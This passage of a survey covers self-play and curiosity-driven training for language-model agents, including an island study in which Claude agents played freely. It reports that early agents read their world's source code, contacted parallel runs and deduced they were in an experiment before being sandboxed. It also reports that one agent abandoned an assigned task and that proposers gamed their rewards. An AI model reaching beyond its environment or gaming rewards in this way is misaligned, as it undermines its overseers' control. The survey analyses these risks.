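The researchers then let a fixed share of failed programs through the gate, using the self-claimed proposer and the self-agreeing solver. With a leak of 5 per cent, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a leak of 20 per cent, but fell to 0.004 at 40 per cent. Someone watching only the average over several kinds of test would have missed this collapse, because that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value.

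In another run, a 5 per cent leak began after 150 steps with a strict gate. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict throughout. The same leak caused a much smaller loss when it was present from the start, which suggests that results vary considerably from run to run.

A strict gate on the training data prevented collapse but did not sustain learning. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, gained more slowly from old problems until about step 440, and then stagnated. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's problems passed the gate, mainly because few were suitably difficult for the solver.

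Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability with every reward they tried, but their runs lasted at most 700 steps. In the most stable runs by He and colleagues, majority voting failed after about 1,000 steps, even though people had written the questions. The models and tasks differ, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but the gate may only delay the collapse of a solver rewarded for agreeing with itself.

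### Equally hard problems can teach different things

A gate can keep out problems without a definite answer, but it doesn't show which of the others are worth practising. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of how much each problem would help the solver on a set of reference problems, which represent what the designer wants the solver to learn.

The estimate uses *gradients*. A gradient is a list with one number for each parameter of the model, and training subtracts a small multiple of it from the parameters to reduce the model's error. Let $g$ be the gradient for a proposed problem with a verified solution, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient for the reference problems. If the solver takes a small training step of size $\eta$ on the proposed problem, its error on the reference problems falls by approximately

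$$\eta\, \langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle,$$

where the brackets mean multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. This is a forecast of learning progress that requires no actual training. Because a problem could score highly just by having a large gradient, the proposer's reward considers only direction:

$$r = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}.$$

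Suppose a model has only two parameters and the reference gradient is (1, 0). The solver gets each of two proposed problems right in a quarter of its attempts, so each earns 0.75 under the difficulty reward. The first problem has a gradient of (3, 4), which gives it an alignment of 0.6, so practising it should help with the reference problems. The second has a gradient of (0, 5), so its alignment is zero. Scaling the first gradient up to (30, 40) would leave its alignment at 0.6. As in Absolute Zero, a problem can earn this reward only if some attempts succeed and some fail.

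The researchers trained the code version of Qwen2.5 in the Absolute Zero loop. They used 32 mathematics problems and their solutions as the reference set and never included them in the proposer's input.

| Proposer reward | Coding accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None, only the solver trained | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty, $1-s$ | 56.9% | 47.7% |
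| Gradient alignment | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The alignment reward did better than the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The gain in mathematics is less certain, because the alignment results varied by about 2.9 points across three runs. The mathematics comparison also favours alignment, because its reference set contained mathematics problems and the difficulty reward had no such information. Alignment also took more computing, about 95 GPU-hours per run against 71. After 69 GPU-hours each, alignment led by only about 1 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. The difficulty reward did no better in mathematics than giving the proposer no reward, although that result comes from a single run.

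### Training a copy to measure progress

SOAR, which Sundaram and co-authors introduced earlier in 2026, directly measures how much the proposer's problems improve the solver. It trains a copy of the solver on a group of new problems, tests the copy on a reference set, and rewards the proposer by the gain in accuracy. This requires no assumption about gradients, but every problem in a group gets the same reward, including any that did not help.

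SOAR requires a lot of compute. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation, each step took 16 short training runs and 17 evaluations to score 256 problems, which between them received only two to four different rewards. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, more than gradient alignment needed for 200 steps. The model ended at 42.2 per cent on coding and 33.2 per cent on mathematics, below where it had started. This is weak evidence against SOAR itself, because the reimplementation had no public code to build on, differed from the original method in five ways and was run only once.

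### Copying the reference

*CompassPlay* also tested gradient alignment on theorem proving in Lean, a programming language in which a compiler can check every step of a proof. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one based on it. The proof of the original theorem supplied the reference gradient, and the easiest way to match that gradient is to repeat the theorem. By the 75th round, 96 per cent of the eligible new theorems were close copies, compared with less than 1 per cent when the proposer was trained with the difficulty reward. In an earlier check, at round 39, 77.5 per cent were identical to the original apart from names and spacing.

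The remedy was to multiply alignment by a novelty factor, $1 - J$, where $J$ is the overlap between the two statements, from 0 (no shared symbols) to 1 (complete overlap). A near-copy with alignment 0.9 and overlap 0.95 scores only 0.045, while a new theorem with alignment 0.5 and overlap 0.3 scores 0.35. The factor kept the share of copies below 0.5 per cent from round 60 on.

With the novelty factor, the solver needed 93 rounds to prove as many theorems as it did in 150 rounds with the difficulty reward, which saved 40 per cent of the computing. After 150 rounds, however, it had proved 2,031 of 3,323 theorems with the novelty factor and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. The difference is only 21 theorems, and each method was run only once. Novelty alone also removed the copies but did worse than the difficulty reward, so the alignment term contributed too.

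### A guide for the proposer

A proposer can also earn the difficulty reward by making problems needlessly complicated. Bailey, Wen and colleagues observed this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), during long runs on the 3,323 theorems that CompassPlay later used. Their proposer began writing theorems with long conclusions of the form "A or B or C". Eventually over 80 per cent of its theorems had such conclusions, compared with under 10 per cent of the target theorems. The solver proved more of the proposer's theorems over time, but practising on them didn't help it prove more of the targets.

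Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, shows the proposer a theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved and asks for a simpler, related one. Another copy of the model, the *guide*, scores how relevant and how clearly stated the result is. The proposer's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}},$$

where $R_{\text{solve}}$ is $1-s$, or zero if every attempt fails or the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent of its batch. A theorem that the solver proves a quarter of the time earns 0.75 if the guide gives it full marks and 0.15 if the guide gives it 0.2. With the guide, the new theorems stayed about as long and complex as the targets.

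The researchers fitted a curve to the number of theorems proved and estimated that the solver would eventually prove 67.1 per cent with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it. This 1.6-point advantage is small, given that the estimates vary by about 1.1 points depending on the data used for the fit. Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem seems to matter more. When the researchers removed both the unsolved theorem and the guide, self-play did no better than practising on the targets alone, which was about 7 per cent worse than the full method.

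After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven because the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and had trained on its successes.

The solver's training method also affects the proposer. Bailey and colleagues tried a common method that made the solver's answers almost identical from one attempt to the next. For nearly every theorem, the solver then succeeded on all of its attempts or none of them, so the proposer received almost no reward and stopped learning.

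*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward for writing a problem on the problem's structure instead of its solve rate. In its system, OPT-Zero, a proposer writes planning problems, such as how to schedule deliveries at the lowest cost, both in words and as formulas. Optimisation software rejects problems without a best solution. For the rest, the reward is higher when the constraints affect one another and lower when they are duplicates, and its target moves as the solver improves. The paper reports that this worked better than a reward based on the solve rate. But the software checks only the formulas, so if the description in words leaves out a constraint, a solver that reads it correctly can still be marked wrong.

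### What still comes from outside

| Method | Outside checker | Supplied problems, targets or answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | One trivial program |
| Majority vote, as tested by He and colleagues | None during training | About 17,000 questions, used without their answers |
| Self-agreement with a gate, as tested by Pu and colleagues | Python, to admit problems | 32 starting problems |
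| CompassPlay, coding | Python | 32 reference problems with solutions |
| CompassPlay, theorems | Lean | 3,323 target theorems |
| SOAR, as reimplemented | Python | About 370 reference problems with answers |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Lean | 3,323 target theorems and a scoring guide refined by hand |
| OPT-Zero | Optimisation software | None |

All of these methods also start from a model trained on large amounts of human writing. Majority voting is the only method in the table that trains without an outside checker, but people supply its questions. In the experiments by Pu and colleagues, the run with a self-claimed proposer, a self-agreeing solver and no gate had neither a checker nor questions from people, and its accuracy in Python fell to 0.007.

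Bailey et al. point out that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their answers imperfectly, so self-play may not need a perfect checker. The results with the leaky gate partly support this, since the solver coped with a leak of 20 per cent but not 40. He et al. expect outside checkers to work better for long training, because a compiler checks a difficult program as reliably as an easy one. But a reliable checker doesn't stop the proposer from writing useless problems. Lean correctly accepted proofs of the renamed theorems and the needlessly complicated ones.

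## Language models that decide what is worth doing

Using Python or Lean to check that an answer is correct doesn't show whether the problem was worth setting. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2024) left that decision to a language model, which they expected to have learned some human judgement from its training text.

### Two filters

OMNI trains an agent that receives a description of a task and a reward for completing it. The method picks the tasks from a large pool:

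1. Test the agent at intervals and keep a running average of its success rate on each task, $p_{\text{recent}}$. Average this again to get a slower version, $p_{\text{gradual}}$.
2. Give each task a weight that rises with its learning progress,

$$\lvert p_{\text{recent}} - p_{\text{gradual}} \rvert,$$

after an adjustment that makes changes at low success rates count for more. The formula ignores the sign, so a task also gains weight when the agent is forgetting it.

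3. Tell a language model how well the agent does on its tasks, and ask which ones a person would find interesting to learn next.
4. Multiply the weight of every boring task by 0.001, then draw tasks for training according to the weights.

The first two steps don't distinguish a new skill from a variant of an old one. Suppose an agent is improving equally fast at making a wooden pickaxe and at nine wood-collecting tasks, which range from two pieces to ten. Learning progress alone gives the pickaxe 10 per cent of the practice. If the language model labels the wood tasks boring, the pickaxe gets 99 per cent. With 99 wood tasks instead of nine, the pickaxe would get 1 per cent without the labels and 91 per cent with them.

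### Results in three worlds

Crafter is a two-dimensional game, similar to Minecraft, in which making one tool often requires another. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 of its tasks as interesting, then added 90 boring ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. BabyAI is a grid world of rooms, keys and balls, with 1,364 possible tasks. AI2-THOR is a realistic kitchen with unlimited possible tasks. The language model GPT-4 proposed the tasks there and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them.

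| Tasks learned (median of ten runs) | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned once its success rate reached 20 per cent in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60 per cent in the kitchen. In BabyAI, every method averaged below 1 per cent over all the tasks, so OMNI's lead there is small in absolute terms.

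In Crafter, OMNI rarely chose the boring tasks for practice but still learned about 68 of them, compared with about 46 for learning progress alone. An agent that learns to collect wood can presumably collect seven pieces too, so practising each number separately wastes time.

The Crafter test was easy for the language model, because the researchers had made the boring tasks by changing a number and the model's instructions included examples of interesting choices. Its labels worked almost as well as those of an oracle built for comparison, but it might do worse where boring and interesting tasks are harder to tell apart. In the kitchen experiments, the other two methods drew on random tasks that were mostly too hard, so GPT-4 may have helped as much by proposing feasible tasks as by proposing interesting ones.

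### Writing the environments too

In the kitchen, the agent could only use the objects already there. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to environments that a language model writes as code. The model could add the ladder that POET's settings did not allow.

This freedom makes the language model's judgement more important. In Crafter, OMNI could measure learning progress on every task in the pool before the language model judged which tasks were interesting. When the number of possible tasks is unlimited, it can measure progress only on tasks the language model has already proposed. If the model never proposes a useful kind of task, measuring learning progress can't reveal the omission.

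Voyager, an agent for Minecraft, uses a language model to choose its next goals and write programs that carry them out. It saves the programs that work for later use. Zhang and colleagues point out that Voyager depends on ready-made commands for the game. OMNI's agent learns the actions directly, which can take more computing but needs no such commands.

### Interesting to whom?

Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that what interests people may not be what a machine can learn from. A person would soon be bored by pouring water from a hundred slightly different jugs, but a robot might need that practice to learn how water moves. OMNI would probably label ninety-nine of the jugs as boring variants, and each would then need a thousand times the weight of an interesting task to get as much practice.

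The opposite mistake does less harm. If the language model recommends an interesting task that the agent can't yet learn, such as cooking a five-course meal, the agent makes no progress on it and the first filter lowers its weight. But OMNI has little protection when the language model rejects a task that people find boring but that would teach the agent a lot.

Zhang and colleagues argue that human judgement is a better guide to what is interesting than a formula. Researchers have repeatedly tried to define interestingness with a formula, and agents have found ways to score well on it without doing anything interesting. People, including scientists, can often sense that something is worth exploring before they know where it will lead. People who use the agent will also want it to have skills that matter to them, and a formula based only on the agent's errors doesn't measure which skills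 those are.

The Crafter results support Zhang and colleagues, since agents did not need to practise the boring variants even to learn them. But a fair test of the objection would need tasks that bore people and still teach a machine something new, and none of the three experiments was designed to include any.

### An island without a task

OMNI still rewards its agent for each task. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT (2026) removed both the tasks and the rewards. They gave 13 agents bodies on a simulated island and left each one alone on its own copy for 30 hours. Each agent was the coding assistant Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7.

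The island has platforms of various heights, two high points called the Peak and the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent receives the position and shape of every object as text and has six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. Throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes, which the researchers left for the agents to discover.

Each session began with the single word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, a program restored the island and cleared the text of the session, leaving only the files the agent had written. The most important were a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques. The model did not change, so the agent could keep what it learned only in its files.

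Agent 9 failed to reach the top of the Spire in its first hour. In the second, it put the rock on a nearby summit, stacked cubes on it and jumped across. It then discovered how to make more cubes and used 31 of them to spell "EKO", the name the researchers had given all the agents. It threw the ring into the sea and laid out a heart as a memorial. After a reset brought the ring back, the agent used it as a basketball hoop, and later bowled the rock at ten cubes. Another agent, whose tower had fallen, arranged three of the fallen blocks into a piece it called "Hubris", according to Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026).

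Agent 10 recorded in its notes that it had juggled two cubes for ten rounds, and it built a monument to the achievement. When it tried 50 rounds, its program reported that all of them had succeeded in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The agent noticed the contradiction and worked out that it had been grabbing the cubes again just after releasing them. It corrected its notes and then completed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds. No outside score prompted this check, but the false record might have stayed if the agent had not attempted more rounds.

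Cloos and colleagues see four signs of play in such episodes: rules the agent makes for itself, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals it pursues for their own sake and readily changes. They leave open whether the agent experiences anything like fun.

### What the agents learned

After the 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent four tasks, with an hour for each. They compared the results with those of 13 identical agents that had never been on the island.

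| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

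The experienced agents had a clear advantage on three tasks. There was no gap on the tallest tower, which may mean that an agent can learn the necessary skills within the hour. However, two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any inexperienced agent's tower.

To find out whether the notes caused these differences, Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files and repeated the four tasks five times. They did this for three agents:

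- Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, agent 2 went from six five-block towers to two on average. Its other scores did not change.
- Without its notes on throwing during a jump, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it put more objects there in the other task, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable.
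- Agent 7 had recorded that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should build towers by throwing them. This was false, and deleting it made the agent's towers taller.

These results are strong evidence that the notes mattered, because each deletion affected the task one would expect. The researchers chose the three agents, though, and the repeated runs tested the same three sets of notes, so the results don't show how often notes help or harm.

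Throwing during a jump also surprised the researchers, who did not know that the coding model that wrote their simulator had added a rule allowing it. Agent 1 discovered the rule when a block rose to 32, about six units higher than it had predicted. It suspected that the block had picked up some of the agent's upward speed, and predicted that a throw on the way down would not go as high. That throw reached 16, compared with 20 for a throw from standing. Six of the 13 agents made the same discovery.

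The comparison shows that 30 hours on the island helped, but it doesn't show that free play was the best use of that time. A fairer comparison would have been with an agent that spent the same 30 hours on tasks chosen by OMNI, or simply following instructions to learn the controls. All four tests also took place on the same island, so they don't show whether anything the agents learned would be useful elsewhere.

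### Did they wander?

As a group, the agents could do more at the end than at the start, so they did not wander aimlessly. But the study tested them only after 30 hours, so it can't show how much each hour contributed. Some agents were still making useful discoveries in the later hours. In hour 23, agent 5 confirmed how to throw during a jump, and in hour 30, agent 11 first reached the Spire.

The second half of Agent 9's run looks much less useful. From hour 15 to hour 30, it laid a different pattern on the ground each hour, including a sundial, a star, a hexagram and several constellations. It used the same twelve cubes, rock and ring each time, although it had learned in hour 3 how to make any number of cubes. Testing a copy of the agent at hour 15 would have shown whether the later hours taught it anything.

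Agent 12 came closest to aimless wandering. For 25 sessions in a row, it read its list of earlier figures, thought of a shape that was missing, and built it. This is almost exactly novelty search, with the list as the archive and the shape as the behaviour descriptor. The agent never ran out of shapes, but it was the only one that never stood on a raised platform, during either its 30 hours or the tests. Its behaviour was narrow even though the shapes varied. It did learn something about laying out blocks, since its program for building a Christmas tree could recover from failed placements.

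A mistake in its notes kept it on the ground. The file listed as a verified fact that a jump lifts the body about 0.02 metres and is useless for climbing, but Agent 1 measured a jump of about 6.5 metres. Agent 12 had added that climbing was a "dead end", which discouraged the one test that could have corrected the mistake. An agent rewarded for prediction error would at least have received some reward for discovering it was wrong.

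Cloos and colleagues also track how many different kinds of activity each agent has tried over time. A language model labels the activities from a fixed list of 25 kinds, five of them catch-all categories, so the total must eventually level off even if an agent keeps inventing new things. Learning and repetition can also look the same in this total, since neither a tenth constellation nor a much better method of building towers would raise it. The agents' files grew at a roughly steady rate throughout, which shows that they kept writing but not that the new notes were useful.

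The agents were also sometimes idle, answering each automatic message with something like a single full stop. In earlier trials, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, even when the software summarised the session to free up space. The hourly resets helped to prevent this. Each agent ran for 30 hours but started afresh every hour with a growing set of notes, so the study doesn't show that an agent can keep itself busy for that long without such help.

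### How much the instructions contributed

Norelli told MIT Technology Review, as relayed by *Media Monitor* (2026), that AI had lacked a machine that could learn by itself, with no outside intelligence providing demonstrations or rewards. The agents on the island had no reward, but an instruction file described each one as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Clawblox's web page for the project, *Is this Machine Playing?*, describes the set-up as "a curious disposition and no goal". According to TechCrunch, as relayed in UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, the set-up did much to encourage human-like behaviour.

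Cloos and colleagues tested this by running five more agents without the character description and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, which suggests that the description was not essential. But these agents still received the same automatic messages and had the template for the knowledge file, which includes places for techniques, hypotheses, and what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. Some of the agents' scientific manner may therefore come from the template.

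The choice of model mattered more. The researchers ran five agents with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, each in its own coding assistant and with the full description of a curious character. Both groups' activities were much less varied. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing files. A language model that searched the records for playful episodes found an average of 38 per run for Claude Opus 4.7, 22 for Kimi and 15 for GPT-5.5.

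The agents behaved quite differently on the same island with the same instructions. With no reward to guide them, they relied on whatever their models had learned in training about what to do next. Nobody can write that learned knowledge as a formula and check what it favours, as one can with a count bonus or learning progress. The coding assistants also differed, so the models may not account for the whole difference.

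Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that she found the behaviour striking but wanted more evidence about the thinking behind it, according to Infobae. In her view, the agents might really be playing, but the paper doesn't establish that they are. This uncertainty affects the claim about play more than the claim about learning, because deleting memories changed what the agents could do, whether or not their earlier activity was play.

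### Other agents left to themselves

Few other experiments give language-model agents so little direction. Cloos and colleagues consider *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov and co-authors, 2025) the closest in design. Its agent also keeps its memory in files, but the researchers explicitly prompt it to propose its own tasks. The agent has no simulated body, and the researchers describe its behaviour without measuring it. *Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025) proposes societies of agents driven by curiosity, with no outside rewards, as a framework for discussion rather than an experiment.

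Project Sid, from 2024, placed up to about a thousand agents in Minecraft. Its designers supplied character traits and community goals, so it was not a true test of agents without tasks, but its agents had similar trouble with loops. SlashGear's *Researchers Let AI Build Its Own Society And The Results Are Bizarre* reports that artists kept picking flowers and guards kept building fences. *Bin yapay zeka kendi köyünü kurdu* (Üren, 2025) describes groups that endlessly exchanged polite remarks or pursued goals they could never reach, until the developers added ways to break the loops.

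Both Project Sid and the island study therefore needed outside help to keep agents from getting stuck. Language models seem good at proposing new things to do but less reliable at detecting when they have stopped making progress. A measure of learning progress could signal this, as it does in OMNI. In the island study, it might have led agent 12 to try something other than another shape.

### Where such agents may explore

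Early runs of the island study showed why exploration needs limits. The agents were not yet isolated from the rest of the computer, and some of them read the source code of their world. Others found parallel runs and began to interact with them. Some worked out from the folders' names and arrangement that they were in an experiment, and wrote notes about what it might be testing. The researchers then put each agent in a sandbox, where it could see only its own files and its only network connection was to the island.

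None of this required a harmful goal. An agent that looks for something interesting has no reason to stop at the edge of its island unless someone enforces that boundary. Reading the source code would also have ruined the experiment, because the agent could have looked up how the rock makes cubes instead of discovering it.

Cloos and colleagues warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and weaken people's control over agents. They want agents to play where it is safe and to follow instructions strictly elsewhere, such as when controlling a car on the road or a robot in a factory. They recommend developing play alongside existing safety methods, with extra monitoring and containment. Their simulator records everything an agent does so that people can replay it later.

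Cloos told Czech television (ČT24, *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*) that such agents can explore when people allow it and follow instructions exactly when told to. The tests partly support him, since the agents did work on the tasks they received. But one inexperienced agent built two towers, declared the job done, and spent its remaining time exploring. It found out how to make cubes with the rock and ended up with at least five towers, but its throws knocked down a tower it had already finished. It could rebuild a tower on the island, but the same habit would do more harm in a warehouse.

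Zhang and colleagues also say that the benefits they hope for depend on solving the problems of AI safety. They cite a 2020 paper by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman on safe open-ended AI, subtitled "Tensions Between Control and Creativity". The jumping throw illustrates this tension. The designers could not have forbidden it in advance because they didn't know it was possible, and forbidding everything they had not foreseen would have prevented the agents' most original discovery. Limiting where an agent can act is easier, because designers don't have to list what it may discover.

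But a sandbox can't make an agent's conclusions correct. The notes are ordinary text, so people can read and edit them before an agent takes them anywhere else. They would need to check even the entries marked as verified, because agent 12's mistake about jumping was marked that way.

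## What maximising an intrinsic reward guarantees

Many failures in the earlier sections happened because training stalled or the agent's estimates were too noisy, so they don't show whether the objective itself was sound. Agent 12, for example, stayed on the ground because it believed a false note that a better learner would have corrected. Theorists can test the objective separately by assuming that training works perfectly and asking whether the best policy under an intrinsic reward gathers the most useful experience.

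### Exploring before the reward is known

On one definition, experience is useful if it prepares the agent for any task that may come later. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a problem with two phases. In the first, the agent acts for a number of episodes and sees no reward. In the second, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function and has to work out a good policy from its records alone. Their algorithm has four steps:

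1. For each state and each step of the episode, set a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and 0 otherwise. Train policies on this reward, and make them choose an action at random once they arrive.
2. Pick one of these policies at random, follow it for an episode and record what happens. Repeat this many times.
3. Use the records to estimate how often each action in each state leads to each next state.
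4. When a reward function arrives, compute the best policy for it in the estimated model.

Some states are almost impossible to reach. If even the best policy reaches a certain room only once in a million episodes, the agent can't learn much about it. But a reward placed there would hardly change any policy's average score, so the algorithm can safely ignore the room.

Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, and $\epsilon$ the amount by which the agent's average score may fall short of the best possible. Jin and colleagues prove that about $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough, leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that matters less when $\epsilon$ is small. With high probability, the agent then stays within $\epsilon$ for every reward function it receives, however many there are. Later algorithms lowered the power of $H$.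 Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that no algorithm can do substantially better than

$$\frac{H^3 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

when the environment's rules may differ from one step of the episode to the next. Doubling the number of states therefore quadruples the number of episodes, and so does halving $\epsilon$. Doubling the number of actions doubles it, and doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by eight.

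An agent that knows its one reward in advance needs only a single factor of $S$. Suppose a button sends the agent to one of 100 rooms at random. If only the red room gives a reward, the agent has to estimate one probability. If any combination of rooms may give a reward later, it needs a good estimate of the whole distribution. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the extra factor as additional sampling that is done once at the start and shared by later tasks. Ignoring constants, exploring first takes fewer samples than training separately for each task once there are more tasks than states. Ridel and Cohen show that the agent can also avoid the extra factor, at least for small $\epsilon$, if the later reward comes from a fairly small set chosen in advance.

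*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one of the later algorithms, which uses a count bonus that shrinks as $1/N$. Kolter and Ng proved that such a bonus shrinks too fast when it is added to a task reward, which can outweigh the bonus and end exploration early. Their proof doesn't apply here because there is no task reward to outweigh the bonus.

### Why the guarantee does not extend to large worlds

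An image of only 100 black or white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible values, about $10^{30}$. If each image is a state, the formula gives more than $10^{60}$ episodes. The number is so large because the guarantee has to cover worlds where every state behaves differently and experience in one doesn't help in another.

Algorithms can explore with far fewer episodes when they know something about the world's structure. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites a method that needs on the order of $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ episodes in worlds with a particular linear structure, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a situation. This bound does not depend on the number of states. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives an algorithm that explores such worlds using a reward based on the agent's uncertainty. Steier warns that the features of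 an arbitrary deep network do not satisfy the linear assumption, so applying these bounds to them can create false confidence.

The guarantee also depends on restarts. If the agent locks itself in a cupboard, it is back at the entrance in the next episode. Jin and colleagues designed their temporary rewards to make the agent cover the environment, so their theorem doesn't establish whether an agent that maximises surprise or empowerment would collect equally good records.

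### Reproducing what another policy would have seen

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) addresses that question with a different standard. One policy explores at least as well as another if the first policy's history can be used to reproduce what the second would have seen.

Suppose one agent reads a thermometer and another tosses a coin that both know to be fair. The first agent can reproduce the second's experience by tossing its own coin, which gives each sequence of heads and tails with the same probability. The second agent can't reproduce the thermometer reading, because its tosses don't depend on the temperature. The first agent has therefore explored strictly better, although the second's observations are more varied.

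The agent doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in, and a single conversion rule has to work in all of them. Viteri and colleagues measure the error of the best rule in the worst world:

$$\delta(E,T) = \inf_{G}\ \sup_{Q}\ d\bigl(G(E_Q),\, T_Q\bigr).$$

$E_Q$ is the distribution of the agent's histories in world $Q$, $T_Q$ is the distribution the agent has to reproduce, and $G$ is the conversion rule. The distance $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. For a yes-or-no answer, an error of 0.5 is no better than a guess. The agent may take any amount of time to collect its history, provided the error approaches zero for every finite stretch of the other policy's experience.

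### The alarm and the display

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it must choose one of two permanent modes. *Inspection* reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display off. *Play* keeps the display on but doesn't reveal this. In play mode, the display shows a digit that depends on which button the agent presses and a colour that depends on a fair coin. The agent knows this rule from the start. If the alarm rings, the agent notices it in either mode.

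An agent that inspects can reproduce everything a playing agent would see. It follows the playing agent's rule for pressing buttons, tosses coins to generate the colours and copies the alarm signals from its own record. The playing agent can't work out what inspection would have shown, because after any period of silence the alarm may still be about to ring or may never ring. Any rule for converting its observations into the inspection result therefore has an error of at least 0.5 in some world. If an agent inspects with probability $s$, the error is $(1-s)/2$, so the best explorers always inspect.

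Several familiar rewards favour play instead:

- **Count bonus.** Each observation earns $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ if the agent has seen it $N$ times before. After inspection, nearly every observation is the same blank signal, and 100 observations earn at most about 20.4. An agent that plays might see 50 blank signals from the silent alarm and two colours 25 times each, which earns about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that every optimal policy skips inspection when the reward covers 64 or more observations.
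- **Prediction error.** The agent can't predict the colour, so each observation of the display has a surprisal of 1 bit, however long it plays. A display that is off earns nothing. With any discount factor below 1, every optimal policy skips inspection.
- **Empowerment.** The agent's buttons determine the digit, which gives it 1 bit of control whenever the display is next to respond. It has no control over a display that is off. Maximising either the discounted total or the long-run average again means never inspecting.

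An agent rewarded for prediction error is drawn to the display by its random colour, which yields surprisal but no empowerment. An agent rewarded for empowerment is drawn to the digit because it can control it, even though the digit yields no surprisal. Removing the coin would therefore stop the display from attracting the surprise-seeking agent, but the empowerment-seeking agent would keep pressing the buttons.

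An error of 0.5 overstates the loss in this example. Viteri and colleagues give the alarm an even chance of never ringing, and each further delay is half as likely as the one before. After ten silent checks, the chance that it will still ring is about one in a thousand, so an agent that skipped inspection would be almost sure of the answer. The error stays at 0.5 only because the criterion is based on the worst world, where the alarm rings later still. But if the question at startup concerned something the agent could never observe afterwards, an agent maximising any of these three rewards would still choose the display and never get the answer.

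### Entropy and skills in smaller worlds

Three other objectives fail in small environments where the agent can't recover what it missed. In one environment, the agent starts in a hall with two rooms and can't leave the room it enters. The *test* action always leads to the left room in one possible world and to the right room in the other, so taking it once reveals which world the agent is in. The *random* action leads to either room with equal probability.

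An agent that maximises the entropy of its state visits chooses *random*, because its visits then divide evenly between the rooms across many runs, whereas with *test* they would all fall in the same room. An agent following the optimal policy therefore learns nothing about which world it is in. Covering every state is a weaker requirement than trying every action. The algorithm by Jin and colleagues avoids this mistake because it tries every action in the hall and can restart.

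In a similar world, an agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards varied actions and varied next states, takes the informative action one time in three. In another such world, an agent trained with DIAYN, which rewards distinguishable skills, takes it at most half the time. If two skills both led to the informative state, an observer could not tell from that state which skill the agent was following, so at most one skill can include the informative action.

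### Learning in instalments

An agent rewarded for changing its beliefs gains nothing from watching a display with a known rule, because the display doesn't change any belief about the world. On the alarm machine, four rewards of this kind favour inspection under any discount. But they can favour different options when the agent has to choose between learning everything at once and learning less in stages.

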